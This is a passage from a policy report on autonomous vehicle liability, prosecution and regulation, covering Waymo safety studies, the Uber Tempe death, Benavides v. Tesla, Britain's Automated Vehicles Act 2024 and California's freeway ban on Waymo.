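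Their first study, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2023), covered 3.8 million driverless miles. It found no injury claims, but only about four would be expected from human drivers over that distance. The second, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo's vehicles with private cars from the same areas, using Swiss Re's data on 500,000 claims and more than 200 billion miles.

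| Over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% |
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% |

The researchers also compared Waymo with recent car models, which are more likely to have automatic emergency braking. The reductions were almost as large, at 90% for injuries and 86% for property damage.

The 92% figure is uncertain because it is based on only two injury claims. By the method used earlier for deaths, the true average could plausibly be as high as 6.3 claims over that distance, which would still be 76% below the human figure. Claims can also arrive late, and both injury claims were still open when the study came out. Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study, so an independent one would be valuable. But the result agrees well with the crash comparisons, including the one by researchers at the Insurance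 Institute for Highway Safety.

Strict liability looks affordable on these numbers. At two claims in 25.3 million miles and $60,000 a claim, injuries would cost Waymo about half a cent per mile. If Waymo instead paid $60,000 for every injury crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault, the cost would be about 4 cents per mile at its reported rate of 0.67 such crashes per million miles. Some crashes injure more than one person and a single brain injury can cost millions, so the real cost could be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with a taxi fare.

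### Cases against operators

Court decisions offer much less evidence, because companies tend to settle serious claims. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death in 2018, for an undisclosed sum. Cruise settled with the woman its taxi dragged in San Francisco, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. The present system seems to pay fairly quickly when victims have severe injuries and strong evidence. But settlements set no precedent, and they reveal almost nothing about what happens to people with less severe injuries, such as a broken wrist.

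In June 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo after a passenger getting out of one of its cars allegedly opened a door into the cyclist's path. The cyclist claimed brain and spinal injuries and argued that the car's system for warning passengers about approaching bicycles had failed. None of the four laws makes clear how much of the blame in such a case belongs to the passenger when the car's software determined where it stopped.

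### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest verdict so far involves driver assistance rather than a driverless car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

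McGee admitted fault and had settled separately. The claimants argued that Tesla was also responsible because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for and oversold what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla. The jury valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages to punish the company.

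The case also shows that proof can be expensive. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but the claimants' expert recovered it from the car's computer. That expense was sensible in a case worth this much, but it would be prohibitive for a $60,000 claim.

Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that the trial court ignored a limit in Florida law and that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The effect of such a limit depends on which compensation figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's $43 million share is $129 million, which would reduce its total bill from $243 million to $172 million. Three times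 the full compensation of $129 million is $387 million, so the punitive award would already be within the limit. A Florida bill to restrict such liability died in committee in March, though its sponsor could bring it back.

The verdict is weak evidence of how juries will treat driverless taxis, because this jury could put two-thirds of the blame on a driver who wasn't looking at the road, and a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame. But the verdict shows that a human driver's obvious carelessness doesn't necessarily protect the company whose software was helping to drive.

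Widen and Koopman call this shared arrangement the "awkward middle". In Mukherjee and colleagues' summary, neither negligence nor product liability gives courts a settled way to divide responsibility between a computer that steers and a person who is supposed to supervise it. Widen and Koopman would give the person at least ten seconds after a warning before they could be blamed. Rachum-Twaig and Perl, whom Mukherjee and colleagues also cite, would create a legal role of "supervisor", with liability that depends on whether the car gave adequate alerts. Both ideas suit a driver whose car suddenly hands back control. They would be less help to McGee, who had a foot on the accelerator and was supposed to be watching the road throughout.

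## When a person or a company can be prosecuted

An insurer can pay for a crash that was nobody's fault, but a criminal court can only convict someone who committed an offence. Serious offences generally require both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind. When a driverless car runs over a cyclist, the car causes the harm but has no state of mind. A court could examine what its engineers and managers knew or intended, but they were not at the scene.

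Only a driver can commit most driving offences. A British motorist who kills someone by driving dangerously can go to prison for life. An engineer who approves dangerous software isn't driving, so prosecutors would probably have to charge manslaughter. To convict, the jury would need to find negligence far worse than the ordinary negligence that leads to compensation.

*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's three ways to assign guilt for what an AI system does. A court can treat the software as the tool of whoever used it to commit a crime, which fits a hacker who steers a car into a crowd. It can convict a developer if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of how they built or released the system. Or it can convict the software itself, which seems pointless because software has no money or freedom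 to lose. For an ordinary crash, the remaining question is what the developer could have foreseen.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may sometimes be nobody we can fairly blame for what a machine does. We normally hold its maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control its behaviour. But a machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither could have predicted.

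Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon decides to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose this one. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

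Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap of this kind isn't inevitable. People decide how to design a machine, whether to release it and who will answer for it, and others can judge those decisions. Her argument applies well to driverless cars, because a developer can know that its software sometimes misjudges cyclists without being able to predict a particular crash. Robotaxis also generally run software that the company has tested and released, so the software doesn't keep learning on the road.

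Even a careful company will fail to foresee some crashes. In those cases it may be right to convict nobody, just as courts acquit careful drivers who couldn't have avoided an accident. A more serious difficulty is that a death may result from many small decisions by different people, none of them bad enough to be a crime, as arguably happened at Uber.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, on the night of 18 March 2018, had a safety driver at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The federal accident investigators reconstructed the last few seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

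- About 6 seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards the centre console.
- At 5.6 seconds, the software detected Herzberg but failed to predict her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, it determined that a collision was imminent but didn't brake hard.
- About 1 second before impact, Vasquez looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Two design decisions explain the lack of emergency braking. Uber's software wouldn't brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver instead. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Meyer (2019) reports that the stated reason for disabling automatic braking was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies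 and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was testing its own product, so the real system might have done worse. Still, even slowing partly from 39 mph could have saved her life.

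Vasquez could probably have prevented the death too. Phone records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer driving towards the spot could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance that takes nearly ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The officer knew to look for someone, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

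Uber had made it easy for a safety driver to stop paying attention. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving, and had received an award for her performance. A camera filmed her at work, but managers rarely checked the footage. The test division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Fortune (2019) reported that the division had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

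The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

### Who answered for it

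Only Vasquez faced charges. Prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County first considered whether Uber was criminally liable, because the local prosecutors had worked with the company on a public safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability", according to WAMC (2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that they gave no further explanation.

The decision is hard to assess without reasons, but it came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Arizona law allows a company to be charged for conduct that its senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated. But prosecutors would have had to prove that the managers' failures amounted to a crime, which is harder than proving that a driver was looking at a phone.

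Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on another phone. She had earlier told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity.

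*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a way to think about this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. According to EPIC, a network of ethnographers, this protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

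The idea only partly fits the Tempe case. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view, and she broke a rule she knew. She deserved some blame, and probation was a fairly lenient sentence for a death. But people are predictably bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and Uber had removed the second person and the backup braking. If there was an injustice, it was that nobody who made those decisions had to defend them in court.

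A remote agent may be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone. The agent in Austin who wrongly answered "No" about a school bus saw the scene only remotely and could give only a one-word answer. If the car had then killed a child, prosecutors might have found it much easier to charge the agent than the people who designed the question.

### Drivers using driver assistance

Prosecutors have an easier case when a car has only driver assistance, because the person at the wheel is still legally the driver. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was charged with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR reports that this was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a driver-assistance system. He later pleaded no contest and received two years' probation.

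A criminal court has to decide whether the defendant is guilty, and it can't divide blame between a driver and a company as the civil jury did in *Benavides*. If prosecutors haven't charged the company, its part in the crash may do no more than reduce the driver's sentence.

### Britain's immunity for the person on board

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would protect the person in charge of a self-driving vehicle much more than American law does. Under section 47 of the Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, this person, called the user-in-charge, doesn't commit an offence because of how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The immunity covers the vehicle's use of signals and lights as well as its steering and speed. It doesn't cover the person's condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk or has no licence can still be guilty of an offence.

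The immunity can continue briefly after the person takes control. If the car is already in a dangerous position, they are not guilty of an offence that results from it, unless their own driving then falls below a careful and competent standard.

Section 48 removes the immunity in these cases:

- The vehicle has issued a proper transition demand and the time to take over has run out.
- The person has tampered with the vehicle so that it drives itself outside its approved places or conditions, or knows that someone else has.
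- The offence concerns where the vehicle has stopped or parked, and the person has chosen to leave it there.
- The vehicle has used a road or zone without payment of the required toll or charge.

A vehicle must also deal safely with a transition demand that nobody answers. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the person keeps their immunity even though the time to respond has run out.

Section 51 puts part of the burden of proof on the defendant, who must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time to take over hadn't run out. If they argue instead that the vehicle acted unsafely after a demand to take over went unanswered, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

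Much of this evidence will be in logs that the authorised self-driving entity probably holds, so defendants will need a reliable way to obtain them.

### Asleep in the driver's seat

Suppose the Act is fully in force and an authorised car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The person in the driver's seat, who is legally the user-in-charge, has fallen asleep. The car's software can't handle the roadworks ahead, so it issues a transition demand that gives the user-in-charge ten seconds to respond. The car will travel about 310 metres in that time.

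If a self-driving car hits a van six seconds after signalling a sleeping occupant to take over, the occupant is immune from prosecution, because the car had to keep driving safely until the time allowed for taking over ran out. The regulator could investigate the company instead.

Suppose the sleeper still hasn't woken after 12 seconds. The car stops in its lane, as its authorisation allows, and a lorry runs into it. The immunity has ended, and the Act treats the sleeper as a driver who behaved in the same way. A driver who sleeps through a warning could well be charged with careless or dangerous driving. But the Act doesn't treat the sleeper as having made the car stop there, so to blame the sleeper for the collision, prosecutors would have to show that being asleep contributed to it.

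If the car had instead driven on into the roadworks, it would have failed to handle the unanswered demand safely. The sleeper would keep their immunity for an offence resulting from that failure.

Authorisation requirements must also aim to make the demand to take over perceptible to anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge, including disabled people. It isn't clear whether the alarm must be able to wake a heavy sleeper. Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) describe a government study of handovers with 97 people in driving simulators. Its results should help regulators decide how long people need to take over.

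German law is stricter with the sleeping driver. Singh and Singh explain that a driver there must stay alert and ready to take over, so the sleeping driver would have broken that duty before the alarm sounded. Britain's Act creates no separate offence of falling asleep, although ministers can change how existing traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge.

### New British offences

The Act also creates or extends several offences. The table shows who could commit them and which were in force, according to the UK Parliament's text of the Act as updated to 11 June 2026.

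| Offence | Who can commit it | Longest prison term | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight (section 53) | Anyone who uses it, or causes or permits its use | 2 years, 5 if it seriously injures someone, life if it kills | No |
| Using an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state (section 54) | The user-in-charge | The same | No |
| Endangering road users so that an automated vehicle kills or seriously injures someone (section 54) | Anyone, for example by interfering with a road sign | 14 years | No |
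| Giving false safety information or withholding it (sections 24 and 25) | Mainly the regulated company | 5 years, 14 if someone dies or suffers serious injury | No |
| Tampering with the software that controls a vehicle (section 55) | Anyone | None, only a fine | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |

The section 53 offence would apply to someone who climbed into the back of a moving car that had only driver assistance, and to a company that ran a driverless taxi without authorisation. A vehicle with nobody able to take control needs both an approved system and a licensed operator overseeing the trip. A defendant has a defence if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that either was missing.

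The immunity in section 47 wasn't in force either. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes a marketing restriction that will start before most of the Act. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a vehicle to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. That should make it harder for a company to encourage drivers to look away and then leave them to face prosecution.

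For companies, the offences about safety information are probably the most important. Prosecutors have to show that the falsehood would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle drives, but they don't have to prove that the company knew its information was false. The company then has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding a guilty mind in a large organisation. Destroying or altering information is a separate offence that requires intent.

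The longer sentence applies when the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Individuals can also be guilty of the basic offence. A company may have to name a person responsible for its safety information, and that person shares its guilt unless they prove they took proper care. A senior manager is also guilty if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. If a British company left part of a crash out of its report, as Cruise did in California, these people could face prison.

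### Corporate crime in four countries

Britain can also prosecute a company for a death under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors must show that the way the company organised its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. This suits a case like Tempe better than trying to find one engineer to blame, because jurors could consider the lack of a second person in the car, the disabled braking and the unwatched footage together. They might still decide that these failings did not amount to a gross breach.

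American federal law makes it easier to convict a company, which can generally be guilty of a crime that any employee commits in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But most homicide cases fall under state law, and convictions over dangerous products are rare. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto that caught fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Federal prosecutors have had more success in cases of concealment. In 2015 General Motors paid $900 million to settle a criminal case for hiding a deadly ignition fault from regulators.

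In Germany a company can't commit a crime, although its employees can. A technical supervisor whose carelessness killed someone could face a charge of negligent homicide. The authorities can fine the company under the law on administrative offences, and the fine can also take away the profits it made from the offence. Volkswagen's 2018 fine of €1 billion over diesel emissions consisted of a €5 million penalty and €995 million in economic benefits.

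Japan's offence of causing death by professional negligence applies only to individuals, so a conviction depends on what particular managers knew. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two former Mitsubishi Motors managers who had failed to act on a dangerous fault in wheel hubs before a wheel came off a lorry and killed a woman. But courts acquitted four former presidents of the railway company JR West over a 2005 derailment that killed 107 people, because the men couldn't have foreseen that the train would derail on that curve.

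The Mitsubishi case supports Johnson's reply to the responsibility gap, because the managers had evidence of the fault and chose what to do about it. The JR West case shows the weakness of a system that can't charge the company. If no individual knew enough to be guilty, nobody is convicted, however badly the organisation managed the risk.

### Are corporate prosecutions worthwhile?

Critics object that a company can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The case of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company, is good evidence for this. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. The fine was about $3.5 million, or a little over $40,000 for each death. The company was already on probation for crimes related to a gas explosion that killed eight people.

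Larger fines would help. Britain's Act lets ministers base the maximum regulatory penalty on a company's turnover, and the German approach can take away whatever the company gained. But shareholders bear the cost of any fine, and may have known nothing about the danger. The threat of prison affects managers more directly, because the company can't serve the sentence for them. It also gives a safety manager a strong argument against a colleague who wants to leave something out of a report.

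The other objection is that fear of prosecution makes people less candid, as it can in safety investigations. An engineer who writes "this may not detect pedestrians at night" has created evidence that the company knew about the danger. If a manager could go to prison because of that memo, the next engineer may mention the problem only in conversation, and the fault will be harder to fix. This is a serious problem for driverless fleets, where one honest report could prevent the same crash in thousands of cars.

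The best approach is to punish concealment more readily than mistakes. Under Britain's safety-information offences, a company that reports a fault fully and on time is safer from prosecution than one that hides it. This encourages companies to be candid with the regulator, though engineers may still be cautious about what they write to each other.

However, a company could try to avoid the offences by not looking for faults, because it would then have little to report. Uber's managers rarely watched the footage that would have shown them that safety drivers were inattentive, so they didn't need to hide a report about it. Corporate manslaughter should remain available for deaths that result from that kind of neglect.

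## How regulators license, restrict and recall driverless fleets

A prosecutor has to wait until someone has committed an offence. A regulator can refuse a company permission to drive in the first place, or keep its whole fleet off a type of road before anyone gets hurt. Regulators have five main controls:

1. Permission. A company must qualify before its vehicles run without a driver or carry the public.
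2. Monitoring. The company reports crashes, mileage and stalled vehicles.
3. Restriction. The regulator limits where, when or in what numbers the vehicles may drive.
4. Suspension. The regulator withdraws permission for a time or for good.
5. Recall. The company must fix a safety defect in every affected vehicle. This can happen at any stage, and in the United States a federal agency oversees it, while states issue the permits.

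### Why one car's fault belongs to the fleet

A company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to estimate what share of them have the defect. For a badly made part, the share may be a few per cent. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could drive them into freeway construction zones, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) puts the share at 100%.

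A software update changes how every car in a fleet drives, whereas revoking a drunk driver's licence affects only that driver. Waymo's recall update reached all of its driverless cars in 13 days. Ordinary recalls are much slower, and many cars never get repaired because their owners ignore the recall letter. Waymo owned every car it recalled, so it didn't need to contact other owners.

Limits on where the cars can drive may work even faster than a repair. In spring 2026, Waymo found another fault. On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent fix ready, so it tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps. NHTSA says every affected car had these changes by 20 April, about two weeks before Waymo filed the recall report.

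### California's staged permits

Since April 2026, a driverless vehicle company in California has had to test with a driver on board, then without one, before it can deploy vehicles for public use. Each stage requires its own permit. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

Cars must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before moving to the next. According to the California State Assembly paper, heavy lorries need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, including at least 100,000 miles of each in California. Vehicles that travel below 25 mph need only 10,000 miles with a driver.

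The threshold for cars, 50,000 miles per phase, is low. Waymo's taxis each cover about 1,000 miles a week, so 50 of them could complete a phase in a week. That distance is also too short to show much about safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with five times that rate would average 0.94 injury crashes in 50,000 miles and have a 39% chance of none. In the first phase, the test driver would also prevent some crashes. The threshold should stop a company from putting an almost untried system on the road, but most of the evidence about safety has to come from later monitoring.

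The other big change is that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a company's operations when something goes wrong. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars kept blocking streets in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a test driver on board, or rule out particular areas, types of road or weather. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem.

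### The construction zone case

The new powers soon had a serious test. Dates up to June come from the amended recall report, and most of the later dates come from the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo limits freeway driving until it has changed its procedures. |
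| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the fleet, and begins returning cars to freeways on 25 June. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. |
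| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public. Waymo says it has also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. |

Waymo's first recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) of 17 June, described planned improvements only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July specifies that the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also did more to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

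KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported Waymo's return to freeways only on 30 July, after a two-month pause. The company may have started with a few cars in June and restored full service later.

The November ban covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and deployment, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and its driverless service on ordinary streets continues. The national pause affects Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the two Californian areas where Waymo used freeways.

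To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The department had given no timetable as of 18 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### Did the recall work?

The recall reached every car but evidently didn't eliminate the fault. Just over four months after the last car received the update, three cars again drove into a closure. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that these incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The software update for Waymo's school bus recall didn't stop every violation either.

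A software update may not remove a fault as completely as replacing a faulty airbag does, because engineers can't anticipate every way construction crews might lay out cones. According to the recall report, the cars entered the zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction. This suggests more than one fault, and it would be easy to fix one and miss another. The recall may not have covered the attempt to pass the highway patrol. The update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles when the cars detect that they may be in a construction zone, but the patrol was holding back traffic on an open road.

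The update may still have helped. The recall report describes 13 incursions in about five weeks of April and May, compared with three cars at one closure in the months after the update. But its effect can't be measured without knowing how many construction zones Waymo's cars passed in each period and whether there were other incursions.

Waymo argues that the events on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that such episodes are "largely isolated incidents". It also cites its 82% reduction in injury crashes. It could add that human drivers crash in construction zones too, and that these crashes kill nearly 900 people a year in the United States. The first argument is reasonable, but a worker on foot has little protection from a car at freeway speed, and a regulator shouldn't have to wait for the first death. Waymo's crash figures don't help its case much because they exclude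 freeways.

The ban seems proportionate. It removed the cars from the roads where they had repeatedly failed and left the street service alone, a partial restriction the department couldn't have ordered under its old rules. It also requires Waymo to convince the DMV before the cars can return. After the May incidents, Waymo restricted itself, wrote the fix and decided when to resume. In the United States, a company doesn't need federal approval for a recall remedy before using it, although NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy was adequate.

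The public didn't hear about the ban for six days. If a danger is imminent, construction crews and passengers should know about it the same day.

### Britain's 2024 Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act puts most of these controls under one national government. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", which requires it to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, the authorisation must state, for each self-driving feature, where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes the test, how to switch the feature on and off, and whether it needs a user-in-charge.

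Two kinds of company then answer to the regulator. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the vehicle maker or software developer, must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must also be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. On journeys made entirely without a user-in-charge, the licensed operator also answers to the regulator. One company could do both jobs.

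The regulator can demand documents from these companies and interviews with their staff. Its sanctions range from compliance notices and fines to withdrawing the authorisation, and they apply both to traffic infractions and when a vehicle stops meeting its requirements. The body that approved a car for motorways would therefore also handle a freeway problem like Waymo's.

Most of this won't be in force before the second half of 2027. The exception is the permit for taxi-like and bus-like services, which has been available since 15 May 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons, a permit can replace some of the ordinary licensing rules. Applications for a pilot scheme opened on 22 May, and the government expected the first passenger services before the end of the year. By early September, no operator in London had finished the first stage.

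### Beijing's gradual removal of the driver

Chinese cities have handled much of the country's licensing, under national guidelines. Beijing removed the safety employee from the car in steps. In 2022 it let companies move that person from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, and later that year to the back. In 2023 it allowed cars with nobody on board in a south-eastern district of the city. City regulations that took effect in April 2025 put the stages into local law as road testing, demonstration services and then pilot operation.

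China's national trial rules of 2021 also require a vehicle to complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) of testing on the roads it will use before it carries people or goods in a demonstration. During that testing it must not commit a traffic offence or be responsible for a crash. The distance is far less than California requires, but California could sensibly copy the rule that vehicles be tested on the roads they will use, because driving 50,000 miles in quiet suburbs does little to show how a vehicle will perform in central San Francisco.

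Beijing's approach gives officials many chances to stop a company before its cars drive with no one inside. But each city can impose its own stages, so a company that has qualified in one may have to start again in another. American companies complain of much the same problem with states.

### Who decides in the United States

Traditionally, the federal government regulates the vehicle and states regulate the driver. NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and oversees recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA doesn't approve new cars before sale. A manufacturer needs an exemption for a vehicle that doesn't comply, such as a robotaxi without a steering wheel. Each exemption normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

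Techdirt reports that Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026, while NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab, which has no exemption, breaks the standards. To reduce the need for exemptions, the government has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law, while the federal government sets vehicle safety standards. In a driverless car the driver is part of the vehicle, so both have a claim to regulate it. A federal safety standard overrides a different state standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. But no federal standard covers how an automated driving system drives, so states have considerable freedom to set their own rules. California issues permits in stages, while Texas relies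 largely on a company's own statement that its vehicles meet the state's requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is working on rules for driving behaviour, which could eventually reduce the states' freedom.

US cities have the least say. Texas bars them from regulating automated vehicles, and in California state agencies issue the permits. San Francisco can issue parking tickets but, unlike London, can't refuse Waymo permission to operate. In July 2026, after robotaxis caused traffic jams on the 4 July holiday, the city took its complaints to Congress (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Its leaders backed a bill by Kevin Mullin, a local member of Congress, for national standards to keep driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7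 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*).

A good reason not to let every city issue its own permit is that one taxi ride can cross several of the Bay Area's roughly 100 cities and towns. But city officials know more than a state agency about their local school run, parades and fire stations. Giving cities the power to set narrow limits at particular places and times would make use of that knowledge without letting one city block a regional service.

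### The bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill, would require makers of driverless cars to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles are safe enough. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, states could no longer enforce laws that stop a company from making or selling a vehicle with the required safety case, and they couldn't require some kinds of crash reports. States would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection and insurance, and injured people could still sue.

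A House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against that draft, though she still expected an eventual agreement. The two parties had not reached one by June.

Lorries have had an easier time. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, set out its main terms for driverless lorries:

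- The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard under which manufacturers must show that a lorry is at least as safe as a human-driven one.
- A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly children.
- Fallback and remote drivers would need to be qualified to drive such vehicles, and they and the dispatchers of driverless lorries would have to work in the United States.
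- Time spent monitoring a lorry would count as driving time. Aurora's 12-hour remote shifts might therefore be too long, since lorry drivers may drive for only 11 hours.
- Companies could use warning beacons on the cab, which would settle Aurora's dispute over reflective triangles.

The office of Rep. Fong, the Californian Republican behind these provisions, says they would override state laws that require a human driver in highly automated lorries.

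The bill is not yet law. Democrats won the House in November, and campaigners want the party to abandon it, partly because they think it would weaken lorry safety standards and let companies deploy untested vehicles. But Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the transport committee, has said he won't start from scratch. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expects work on a long-term bill to continue next year.

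### Should federal law override the states?

The main argument for overriding state rules is that 50 sets of them would be expensive and wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) warns of a "patchwork" of state regulation. The warning is most persuasive for long-distance lorries, because a lorry that can legally drive itself across Texas and Arizona isn't much use to a haulier if it has to pick up a driver at the next border. Robotaxis mostly stay in one area, so differences between states affect them less.

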